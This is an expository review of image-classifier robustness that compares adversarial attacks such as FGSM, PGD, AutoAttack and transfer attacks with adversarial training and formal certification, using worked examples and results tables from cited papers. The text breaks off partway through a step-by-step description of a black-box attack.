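# Finding and reducing weaknesses in image classifiers: adversarial testing, adversarial training and robustness certification compared

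## What attacks, adversarial training and certificates each do

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "three-toed sloth" or "race car". Most current classifiers are neural networks. The good ones rarely err on ordinary photographs, but they can err when somebody has altered a photograph by an amount too small to see. Researchers use three kinds of method to deal with this weakness. Adversarial testing searches for altered images on which the classifier fails. Adversarial training changes the classifier so that fewer such images exist. Certification proves that no alteration within a stated range will make the classifier fail on a particular image.

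Inside the classifier, the network computes one score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. Write $F_j(x)$ for the score that image $x$ gets for class $j$, and let $y$ be the correct class. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other:

$$m(x) = F_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} F_j(x)$$

The classifier's answer is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. The margin is measured in units of score, so a small change to the pixels may change the answer even when the margin is large.

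Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, give an example with two pictures of a sloth that look the same to a person. A classifier labels one a three-toed sloth and the other a race car, each with more than 99% confidence. The pictures differ by at most 0.0078 in each pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, that is about two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

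The sloth picture that the classifier labels a race car is an adversarial example, an input altered within agreed limits so that the classifier gets it wrong. The threat model sets those limits and defines what the attacker knows about the network. For the sloth, the limit applies to the largest change to any single pixel value (the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the change). This limit is called the perturbation budget, ε, and is about 2/255 here. Another common measure is the $\ell_2$ norm, the Euclidean distance between two images treated as long lists of numbers. A specification combines the threat model with the requirement that the answer stay correct, giving a precise statement of how the classifier must behave on a stated set of inputs. Kohli and colleagues define a bug as a programmer would, as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification, so the misclassified sloth is a bug however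 well the classifier does on average.

### How the methods arose

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to two groups, who found it independently. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade neural networks and support vector machines, an older type of classifier, by solving a minimisation problem. Szegedy and colleagues observed the same fragility in deep image classifiers in 2013 and coined the term "adversarial example".

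The 2013 work by Szegedy and colleagues already contained rough versions of all three methods. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that a standard optimisation routine reliably found adversarial examples in that work. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the human eye could not tell them from the originals. The same altered image often fooled networks with a different architecture or different training data. Training on adversarial examples could help a network generalise, but generating each one took too much computation for this to be practical yet. Szegedy and colleagues also bounded how much a network can amplify a change to its input, and a certificate can be built from such bounds. Large bounds prove very little, however, and Brau and colleagues report that these were particularly large.

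For some years, verification lagged well behind testing. In 2017 Goodfellow and Papernot, in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, compared the field with ordinary software engineering, where engineers both test a system (run it and watch for defects) and verify it (argue convincingly that it will not misbehave over a very broad range of circumstances). The first verification system they describe, from 2010, handled networks with fewer than a dozen hidden units. Later systems handled much larger networks, but some did so only by making assumptions that an adversarial example could violate. They wrote, "We should verify, but so far we only know how to test." Two years later Kohli and colleagues set out a programme for testing efficiently whether a model meets its specification, training models that meet it, and proving formally that they do.

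### Four accuracies and their order

Clean accuracy is the share of a fixed set of labelled test images that the network classifies correctly when they are unaltered. People usually quote this figure, but the sloth example shows that it implies little about accuracy on altered images.

The figure one would like to have is true robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, write the condition for a single image as a minimisation. In the notation above, an image $x$ counts if

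$$\min_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} m(x') > 0,$$

that is, if the margin stays positive even at the worst point within the budget. Checking every point is hopeless. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of tiny colour photographs, has 3,072 pixel values. With a budget of 2/255 and ordinary whole-number brightness levels, most of these can take five values each, and the number of candidate images then has more than 2,000 digits.

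Two other figures can be computed. An attack is an algorithm that searches for adversarial examples, and accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a given attack. A verifier is a program that tries to prove the specification, which is that the network classifies an image correctly under every allowed change. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the verifier succeeds.

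The order of the three robust figures follows from the definitions. Suppose a verifier has certified an image. The proof covers every allowed change, so the image is truly robust. Now suppose an image is truly robust. No allowed change breaks it, so no attack can have broken it, and it is among the survivors of whatever attack somebody ran. The certified images are therefore a subset of the robust images, which are a subset of the survivors:

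$$\text{certified accuracy} \le \text{true robust accuracy} \le \text{accuracy under attack}$$

Clean accuracy is the highest of these figures, because an attacker is allowed to leave the image unchanged. Maleki and Adibi (2026) give the same ordering in *Cascading Robustness Verification* and conclude that accuracy under attack and certified accuracy should be brought together until they determine the true robust accuracy, which lies between them. A stronger attack can only lower accuracy under attack, and a better verifier can only raise certified accuracy. An image counts as not robust once any attack causes a misclassification, and as robust once any verifier certifies it.

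All of this holds only when the network, the images and the threat model are the same, so one network's certified accuracy at a budget of 2/255 can easily exceed another network's accuracy under attack at 8/255.

The middle figure is known for a few small networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) presents a verifier that, given enough time, determines whether any allowed perturbation of an image would make the network misclassify it. The paper tests the verifier on classifiers for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and compares the results with those of projected gradient descent (PGD), a strong attack, and with the best previously published provable bound for the same networks. The table restates the paper's error rates as accuracies, in per cent. Each row is a separate network of the same design, and pixel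 values run from 0 to 1.

| Budget ε | Clean | Under PGD attack | True robust | Certified by the earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11 | 95.89 | 95.62 | 94.18 |
| 0.2 | 95.77 | 90.46 | 89.32 | 82.50 |
| 0.3 | 88.60 | 77.30 | 74.21 | 64.97 |
| 0.4 | 73.87 | 60.78 | 51.02 | 37.51 |

At the smallest budget, the attack and the older proof method both give adequate estimates of the network's robust accuracy. At 0.4, the attack overestimates it by almost ten points and the older proof method underestimates it by more than thirteen. Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD was far more likely to miss when the nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the budget. These are small networks, and a full run over the test set took about ten hours on eight processors. For larger networks, the exact figure in the middle column is normally unavailable.

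### Why a test bounds failure from the wrong side

Goodfellow and Papernot make the same point in terms of failures. If testing finds $n$ inputs that break the system, the engineer knows that at least $n$ such inputs exist. Testing therefore gives a lower bound on the failure rate, but a security guarantee needs an upper bound. They quote Edsger Dijkstra's remark about programs that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs."

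In the top row of the table, for example, the network misclassifies 189 of the 10,000 MNIST test images before anyone alters them. PGD raises that number to 411, so at least 411 images fail. The earlier proof method certified all but 582, so at most 582 fail. The exact count is 438, so an engineer who had only the attack would have undercounted by 27 images without any way of knowing it.

A test result does not limit how large the shortfall can be, even if 27 in ten thousand sounds tolerable. Kohli and colleagues report that many models looked robust against weak attacks and then showed essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones. Goodfellow and Papernot explain that an attacker can use inputs the tester did not try, so a network that withstands a quick attack may fail against one that uses more computation. Yet they recommend CleverHans, a library of attacks they had built, on the ground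 that high accuracy against one of its attacks "conclusively shows that the defense is strong". By their own argument, such a result shows only that the defence withstood that attack.

### What each method produces

Only attacks find a classifier's weaknesses directly, although adversarial training and certification are sometimes listed as ways to do so too. A successful attack produces an image that anyone can run through the classifier to confirm the failure, however crude the attack was. If an attack finds no such image, that shows only that this particular attack failed.

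Adversarial training does run attacks, at every step, and so it generates failures in great numbers. But it generates them in order to adjust the network's weights, and the next version of the network may handle the same pictures correctly. What comes out at the end is a different classifier, usually a more robust one, with no list of its remaining weaknesses and no proof about them. To learn how robust it is, somebody has to attack it afresh or run a verifier on it. Brau and colleagues classify the methods along these lines: adversarial training makes a network more robust and certifies nothing, while formal verification certifies and leaves the network as it was. (Some methods, which later sections describe, do both.)

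Robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may be very hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier can be certified on every input, because a simple formula gives the distance from the input to the nearest point where the answer changes, but if those distances are tiny, the certificates guarantee little robustness.

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) report results for two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture, under a perturbation budget of 2/255. The first, trained adversarially, has 88.67% clean accuracy and 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The second used certified training, which lowers a provable bound on the worst-case loss or an approximation to it, and has 79.21% clean accuracy and 68.39% under AutoAttack. The verifier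 certified 65.08% of images for the second network. Melis and colleagues put the first network's certified accuracy at about zero because the verifier proved none of the first ten images robust within 1,000 seconds each.

Despite that zero, the adversarially trained network could still be the more robust of the two. True robust accuracy lies between 65.08% and 68.39% for the certifiably trained network and between about zero and 72.41% for the adversarially trained one. Only the certifiably trained network comes with a guarantee. Ten images is also a small sample. If the verifier could prove a quarter of all images, it would still fail on ten in a row about one time in eighteen. But the result was the same for all five adversarially trained networks in the study, so the difficulty of verifying them is probably real.

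Other experiments show how much a certified figure can depend on the verifier. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) presents a verifier for changes measured by Euclidean distance and reports a certified accuracy of 79.5% on one MNIST network, against an upper bound of 84% from attack. Four other verifiers certified 0% of images on the same network, while a crude bound that took about a second certified 77%. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, have since raised certified accuracy on five other networks by between 17 and 57.5 points over the best earlier methods. The networks were unchanged, so the gain came entirely from better proofs. Maleki and Adibi got a similar effect by running two existing verifiers in turn, which certified 36% of images, compared with 22% for the more computationally demanding one alone.

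An uncertified image either has an adversarial example nearby or is robust but the verifier could not prove it. Maleki and Adibi call the second case a false negative and describe the verifier as identifying the image as non-robust, which makes it easy to confuse the two cases. Brau and colleagues have the verifier return "unknown", which is more accurate.

Complete verifiers are the one exception, because given enough time they either prove robustness or find an adversarial example. Tjeng and colleagues' program was a complete verifier, which is how it found the 27 failures that PGD missed. Li and colleagues observe that an attack that found an adversarial example whenever one existed would also be a complete verifier. But complete verification of common networks is NP-complete, meaning that the running time of every known method can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. If a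 complete verifier reaches its time limit first, the image remains undecided, as it does when an incomplete verifier fails.

A certificate proves that a network's answer stays the same for every picture near a given one, but as Brau and colleagues point out, a network that is confidently wrong about a picture can be provably wrong about everything near it. Certified accuracy avoids this problem by counting only images that the network also classifies correctly. This requires the correct labels, which are known for a test set but not for new pictures in use. The lower bound also holds only if the verifier is sound for the network as it actually runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes networks with deliberately planted failures. Two leading verifiers caught one of these failures and missed all the others. In the cases they missed, one verifier wrongly reported 97% robust accuracy,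 and the other wrongly passed 97 images as safe and ran into errors on the remaining three.

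## Deciding what counts as a failure

Attacks, adversarial training and verifiers all work on a set of allowed images, which researchers must choose first. If they choose badly, an attack may find failures that do not matter, and a verifier may prove something irrelevant. Goodfellow and Papernot therefore put the definition of the "legal inputs", the images that the classifier should get right, before verification. In practice, most researchers take a test image and allow every image within a fixed distance of it, a set they call a ball whatever its shape.

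### Measuring a change

Besides the $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ norms, researchers often use the $\ell_1$ norm. If $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th pixel value, the three are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |\delta_i|.$$

Suppose a grey picture has four pixels with the values 0.50, 0.20, 0.80 and 0.40, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Changing them to 0.53, 0.16, 0.80 and 0.52 alters them by 0.03, −0.04, 0 and 0.12. The $\ell_\infty$ norm of the alteration is the largest absolute change, 0.12. The $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.19. The $\ell_2$ norm is $\sqrt{0.0009 + 0.0016 + 0.0144} = 0.13$. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.10, the altered picture lies outside the ball only because of its last pixel.

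A common $\ell_\infty$ budget for colour pictures is 8/255. It lets all the values in a picture change at once, each moving up or down by at most eight of the 255 brightness steps, or about 3% of the full range. On a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, changing every value by eight steps gives an $\ell_2$ norm of about 1.74 and an $\ell_1$ norm of about 96. Both are far above the budgets researchers use in those norms, so a budget means little without its norm. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) compares classifiers at an $\ell_2$ budget of 36/255, or about 0.14. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) uses an $\ell_1$ budget of 4 for CIFAR pictures.

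Even with the norm fixed, a single budget can allow very different changes to an image. An $\ell_1$ budget of 4 is enough to turn four values from black to full brightness, or to move all 3,072 values by a third of a brightness step. Shirian and colleagues reran three $\ell_1$ attacks with a cap on the change to any single value. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained network, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the attacks' success, so most of that success did not depend on the conspicuous changes the attacks had been making.

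A certificate in one norm covers some changes measured in another, but often very few. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the conversion in *Position*. If a network is safe against every change with an $\ell_2$ norm up to $r$, the guarantee covers every $\ell_\infty$ change only up to $r/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. This is because changing every value by $s$ gives an $\ell_2$ norm of $s\sqrt{d}$. For CIFAR-10 and an $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, the $\ell_\infty$ limit is 0.65/255, less than one brightness step.

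### The budget, the attacker and the images

The usual argument for a small budget is that people cannot see the change, so the correct label cannot have changed. Goodfellow and Papernot acknowledge that this makes the ball of allowed changes conservative and somewhat arbitrary. The true region of pictures with the same label is presumably larger and has an irregular shape that nobody can write down. A budget of 8/255 is a convention about which changes are safe to ignore, not an estimate of what an attacker can do.

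The threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can calculate which changes will reduce its accuracy most, while a black-box attacker sees only the network's answers. This matters for testing because a network may withstand an attacker who knows little but fail against one who knows more. A certificate holds whatever the attacker knows, because it covers every change in the ball. However, Cullen and colleagues point out that an attacker who can read certificates learns where adversarial examples cannot be, and so where to look instead. They advise showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

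A certificate applies only to the neighbourhood of one image, and nobody can list all the images a classifier will meet, so certified accuracy on new images is a statistical estimate. Mangal and colleagues suggest using Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one. With 10,000 test images, it puts the estimate within 1.4 percentage points of the true value at 95% confidence, and with 100 images, within about 14. Both figures assume that the new images come from the same source as the test images and that the test images weren't selected by difficulty.

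Competition benchmarks often violate the second assumption deliberately. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one whose designers discarded the CIFAR-10 images that a long PGD attack could break, along with those that a simple bound could certify. They drew 100 images for each network from the remainder. A verifier's success rate on these images is very informative about the verifier, but almost uninformative about the network's certified accuracy on ordinary pictures.

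### Balls that are too small or too large

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) show why no radius is quite right. They replace the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an $\ell_2$ norm of 19. Random noise of the same norm, spread over the whole photograph, is imperceptible. A ball with a radius below 19 leaves out noise that the classifier should ignore. A larger ball includes the image with the pineapple, and a classifier that is robust over the whole ball must still label that image "goldfinch".

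An ordinary adversarial example changes the classifier's answer but not the correct label, and an invariance-based adversarial example does the reverse. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives image $x$ a different correct label. A perturbation budget below $\varepsilon^*(x)$ may exclude large changes that keep the correct label, such as moving a finely striped picture sideways by a pixel. If the budget exceeds $\varepsilon^*(x)$ and the classifier gives the same answer for every change within it, invariance-based examples must exist.

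A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one is out of reach because building it would be as hard as classifying pictures perfectly. It would have to place each picture closer to every picture with the same label than to any picture with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues observe that anyone who had such a measure could classify perfectly by copying the label of the nearest labelled example.

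Researchers tested on MNIST whether changes within a fixed budget could make people see a different digit. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to guide the changes. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the altered images, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% of its images and the researcher on 88%.

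The team then ran a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at that same budget. On the program's 100 images, its answers matched the original test labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof behind the 87% is mathematically correct, but it guarantees only that the classifier's answer will not change, and for many of these images the answer should have changed. The same problem may also affect the last row of the MNIST table in the previous section, where the budget is also 0.4, because "true robust accuracy" there means agreement with the original label, even when the digit has become a different one.

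How much of this applies to photographs depends on the budget. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.4 is very large, and 0.5 would let an attacker turn any picture plain grey. For colour pictures, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a shower-curtain print, and changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people labelling CIFAR-10. None of their examples uses a change as small as 8/255. At the usual $\ell_\infty$ budgets for photographs, the ball is therefore more likely to be too small than too large. They did find that even MNIST networks trained against budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did. But the test pictures lay well outside those smaller balls, so this is a side effect of the training and does not contradict any guarantee within them.

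Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, went much further from the original picture. The attack sets a minimum size for the change and looks for a picture that the network still labels as before. On CIFAR-10 the network's label stayed the same every time, with almost complete confidence, even as the pictures turned into coloured noise. Five people who tried to label the pictures recognised 88% at an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.5 and about 8% at a distance of 16, where they mostly chose "cannot tell". The 8% figure rests on only 12 judgements, but the fall is too steep to be an accident of the sample. The attack also succeeded every time on an adversarially trained network that withstood ordinary PGD on 45% of images.

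Unlike the altered digits, these pictures have no new correct label, so they are not invariance-based examples by Tramèr and colleagues' definition. Their $\ell_2$ distance from the originals is also more than a hundred times the budget of 36/255, so they refute no certificate at that budget. They expose a gap in the specification, which doesn't define how a classifier should treat a picture of nothing. One could require the classifier to decline to answer, but that is hard to enforce against an informed attacker. A detector that compared the network's internal features with those of normal pictures flagged all of Borji's images. Once the attack also aimed for normal-looking features, the detector flagged none, and the attack still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

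### Camera movement and generated shifts

Some specifications use a range of physical movements instead of a ball of pixel changes. The MetaRoom benchmark, described by Kaulen and colleagues, uses a classifier that identifies indoor objects in images from a robot's camera. The predicted label must stay the same as the camera slides along one axis or turns about another. A dense three-dimensional scan of the room provides the view from each position.

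For the competition, the designers recorded the lowest and highest value that each pixel takes during the movement and gave the verifier those ranges. This makes the problem fit standard tools, but the ranges also include many pictures that no camera position would produce. A proof over all of them still covers the real movement, but a counterexample may be a picture that the camera could never take. The movements are also tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree, so even a proof gives little assurance about a robot that drives around a room.

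Other changes have no convenient physical description, but a generative model can produce examples of them. In the competition's distribution-shift benchmark, such a model takes an MNIST digit and a short list of numbers and generates a sheared version of the digit. The designers joined this model to the classifier, and the verifier treats the two as one network. It tries to prove that the classifier is right for every list of numbers within a ball. Small changes to those numbers can change the values of many pixels by a large amount, so the specification covers images that a pixel ball of any sensible size would miss. But the guarantee covers only images that the generative model can produce, and it assumes that those images are valid digits.

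### No failures or few failures

Everything so far has treated a single failure in the ball as decisive. That suits an attacker who searches for failures, but it is a strange standard for sensor noise, which does not search. Probabilistic robustness asks how often the classifier is right when the change is random:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x, \gamma) = \Pr_{\delta}\big[f(x + \delta) = y\big],$$

where $f$ gives the classifier's answer, $y$ is the correct label and $\delta$ is a random change within radius $\gamma$. The user has to choose the distribution of $\delta$ as well as the radius.

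Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared training methods by both this standard and the worst-case one. Their 229 trained models cover 7 datasets, 10 architectures and 13 training methods. The table gives results in per cent for one architecture, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The random changes are drawn from a uniform distribution, and the radius of 0.03 is close to 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | PR, radius 0.03 | PR, radius 0.12 |
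|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85 | 0.00 | 97.64 | 47.07 |
| With random noise | 94.17 | 0.00 | 99.12 | 70.48 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.83 | 46.34 | 99.63 | 94.85 |

The standard network fails on every image under attack but almost never fails under random noise of a similar size. Adversarial examples are close to nearly every image but take up very little of the space around it.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness (PR) "for free", and cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because they average PR only over images that the network classified correctly before noise was added, and the adversarially trained network classified fewer of them correctly. Multiplying PR by clean accuracy gives roughly the share of all test images that the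 network gets right both before and after the noise. At radius 0.03, that share is 93% for the standard network and 84% for the adversarially trained one. At radius 0.12, it is 45% and 80%. When there is no attacker, the standard network is therefore the better choice for slight random noise, and adversarial training helps only when the noise is heavy.

### Whether certifying such balls is worthwhile

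Critics of $\ell_p$ balls (the general name for balls in any of these norms) say that real attackers ignore them. Before answering this objection, Mangal and colleagues explain that critics consider the threat model too weak, because a real attacker isn't limited to small changes, and also too strong, because it gives the attacker control of every pixel, which someone putting a sticker on a road sign does not have. They also admit that few practitioners have adopted certified defences.

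Their main reply is that robustness in a small ball is a minimal requirement. If a meaningless change too small to see can alter the answer, the network must be relying on something it should not. This seems right, and it makes the ball a necessary test for safety-critical uses, but it does not establish how much passing the test is worth.

They also argue that the methods carry over to other kinds of change. Although a rotation is not a small pixel change, one can describe it by its angle and put the ball around that angle. The camera and shear benchmarks support this, since general-purpose verifiers can work on both. They doubt that anyone can specify visual similarity formally. A second network could judge it, but an attacker might fool both networks at once. That is a good reason to use balls when nothing better is available, but the guarantee still covers only the changes inside the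 ball.

The formal part of the defence is a theorem that extends the lower bound given by certified accuracy from a fixed test set to new images from the same source. It assumes that images with different correct labels are at least $2\varepsilon$ apart, and that the correct label never changes within $\varepsilon$ of an image. Mangal and colleagues call this assumption mild and cite evidence that standard datasets are well separated. But even when the images in a dataset are well separated, a person may see a different class in an altered image within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. The altered MNIST digits violate the second condition at a budget of 0.4, so the theorem does not apply there. The assumption is much more plausible for photographs at a budget of 2/255.

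Cullen and colleagues point out that attacked images can be certified too. Suppose a network's answer changes at a distance of 3/255 from a photograph, and a verifier certifies images at a radius of 2/255. An attacker who moves the photograph by 6/255 may land well inside the region of the wrong class, and the verifier will then certify the wrong answer. Mangal and colleagues prove that if a system checks each incoming image and answers only when the certificate holds, no answer comes from an adversarial example. This doesn't contradict the example above, because the proof assumes that the attacker moved the image by no more than the certified radius, in which case the original lies inside the certified ball and gets the same answer.

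Cullen and colleagues grant that certificates improve security somewhat, but they fear that the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other precautions. They support this prediction with argument, not with a study of users. The mathematics is not in dispute, but it is unclear whether attackers will keep to the budget. Mangal and colleagues themselves list known physical attacks that include patterned eyeglasses and T-shirts that defeat face recognition, and patches that cause a stop sign to be classified as a speed limit sign. These alterations are all plainly visible, and a certificate at 8/255 does not cover any of them.

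## Searching for adversarial examples around an image

Once researchers have chosen a ball of allowed images, an attack has to find a point in it where the network's answer is wrong. The scores are a fixed function of the pixel values, so this is an optimisation problem. For an image $x$ with $d$ pixel values and the correct class $y$, the attack tries to solve

$$\max_{x'} L(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ and } \ x' \in [0,1]^d,$$

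where $L$ is a loss, a number that rises as the network does worse on the image. The negative margin would serve, but the usual choice is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

Random changes rarely find such a point, as Zhang and colleagues showed with random noise. A white-box attacker can do far better by computing the gradient, which consists of the slopes of the loss with respect to each pixel value. One backward pass through the network computes all 3,072 slopes for a CIFAR-10 image.

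Minimum-norm attacks look for the smallest change to each image that causes an error, and return the size of that change as a distance. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses these distances to plot accuracy under attack at every perturbation budget from a single run.

### From one step to many

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, takes a single step:

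$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Every pixel value moves by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, no other change in an $\ell_\infty$ ball could raise it more, and the rise would be ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Invisible changes can be enough to fool the classifier because their small effects add up. With 3,072 values and a budget of 8/255, an average absolute slope of only 0.1 would raise the loss by almost 10.

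The loss of a real network bends, however, and a direction that is right at the original image may be wrong at the edge of the ball. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, gives the $\ell_\infty$ version:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

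Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the allowed range to the nearest value inside it. The attack increases the loss, despite the word "descent" in its name.

Take a grey picture with the four pixel values 0.50, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.80, a budget of 0.10 and a step size of 0.07. Suppose the margin is

$$m(x) = 1.45 - x_1 + x_2 - x_3 + 10\,(x_4 - 0.82)^2,$$

and the attack uses the negative margin as its loss. Raising the first and third pixels lowers the margin, and so does lowering the second. Raising the fourth also lowers it, but only as far as 0.82.

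| Stage | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.184 |
| Step 1, before projection | 0.57 | 0.13 | 1.04 | 0.87 | – |
| Step 1, after projection | 0.57 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.035 |
| Step 2, before projection | 0.64 | 0.06 | 1.07 | 0.80 | – |
| Step 2, after projection | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.046 |
| Gradient-sign method instead | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.014 |

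In the first step the third pixel overshoots full white, and the projection brings it back to 1.00. The fourth pixel passes 0.82, so its slope changes sign and the second step moves it back down. The first two pixels reach the edge of the budget. The margin is now negative, so PGD has found an adversarial example. The gradient-sign method pushes the fourth pixel to 0.90 and narrowly fails to find one.

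The example also shows a weakness of PGD. With a fixed step of 0.07, the fourth pixel keeps jumping between 0.80 and 0.87 and never settles at 0.82.

A run can also end on a local peak of the loss that is too low to change the classifier's answer. PGD therefore usually starts from a random point in the ball, and careful testers run it from several. Durgule uses three random starts, with 20 steps per run and a step size of a quarter of the budget, and an image survives only if all three runs fail. This takes 60 gradients per image.

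### AutoAttack

The tester chooses PGD's step size, loss and number of restarts, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attribute these overestimates in particular to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

Auto-PGD adjusts the step size automatically, so the tester chooses only the number of steps. It starts with a step of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points in the run. It halves the step size and returns to the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving at the current step size. Each update keeps part of the previous movement as momentum.

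Cross-entropy can make PGD fail because it depends on the scale of the network's scores. Suppose a network gives the correct class a score of 3 and the only other class a score of 1. The probability of the correct class is then 0.88. Multiplying all the network's scores by 10 does not change its predictions, but it brings this probability so close to 1 that single-precision arithmetic rounds it to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy becomes exactly zero, and PGD makes no progress. Croce and Hein found a published network on which this happened for almost every pixel. Simply dividing its scores by a constant made PGD work much better.

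Their replacement is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. With the scores sorted from highest to lowest as $F_{(1)}, F_{(2)}, F_{(3)}, \dots$, it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{m(x)}{F_{(1)}(x) - F_{(3)}(x)}.$$

Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the top and bottom equally, so the loss stays the same.

AutoAttack runs four attacks, and an image survives only if all of them fail:

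- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy, with 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, which aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, a minimum-norm attack that also uses gradients and aims at the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search with 5,000 queries that uses the scores but no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published networks without random components. The accuracy it measured was lower than the original paper reported in all but one case, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in 8. In the exception, the accuracy was within 0.03 points of that from a PGD evaluation with 180 restarts. The table shows the accuracies, in per cent, of four of their CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of about 8/255.

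| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Modified training loss | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

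On the adversarially trained network, the results of the three gradient-based attacks are within half a point of each other. On each of the other networks, at least one attack fails badly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy barely lowers the third network's accuracy, while Auto-PGD with the DLR loss reduces it to zero. FAB finds no adversarial examples for the last network. At its worst, Auto-PGD with the DLR loss is just under 12 points behind the best single attack, the smallest such gap of the four attacks.

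### Searching with the outputs alone

If the network returns its scores, a black-box attacker can estimate the gradient by changing one pixel value at a time, but this takes over 3,000 queries per step on a CIFAR-10 image. Square Attack instead tries random changes to square patches, keeping each one that increases the network's loss. When the network returns only its chosen label, the attacker has less information and typically has to start from an image that is already misclassified and work back towards the original.

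Another approach is to train a substitute network, attack it with gradients, and hope that the resulting picture also fools the target. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, caution that even the best of these transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. Giving the substitute the same architecture as the target isn't enough to make the two networks similar, so a failed transfer attack is weak evidence that the target is robust.

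Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *Contract And Conquer*, combine this approach with a convergence guarantee. For one target image, their method works as follows:

1. Ask the target network to label the image and the 299 closest pictures from a random sample of 10,000.
2. Train a small substitute network to reproduce those labels.
3. Attack the substitute with gradients inside the allowed ball, and send the resulting picture to the target.
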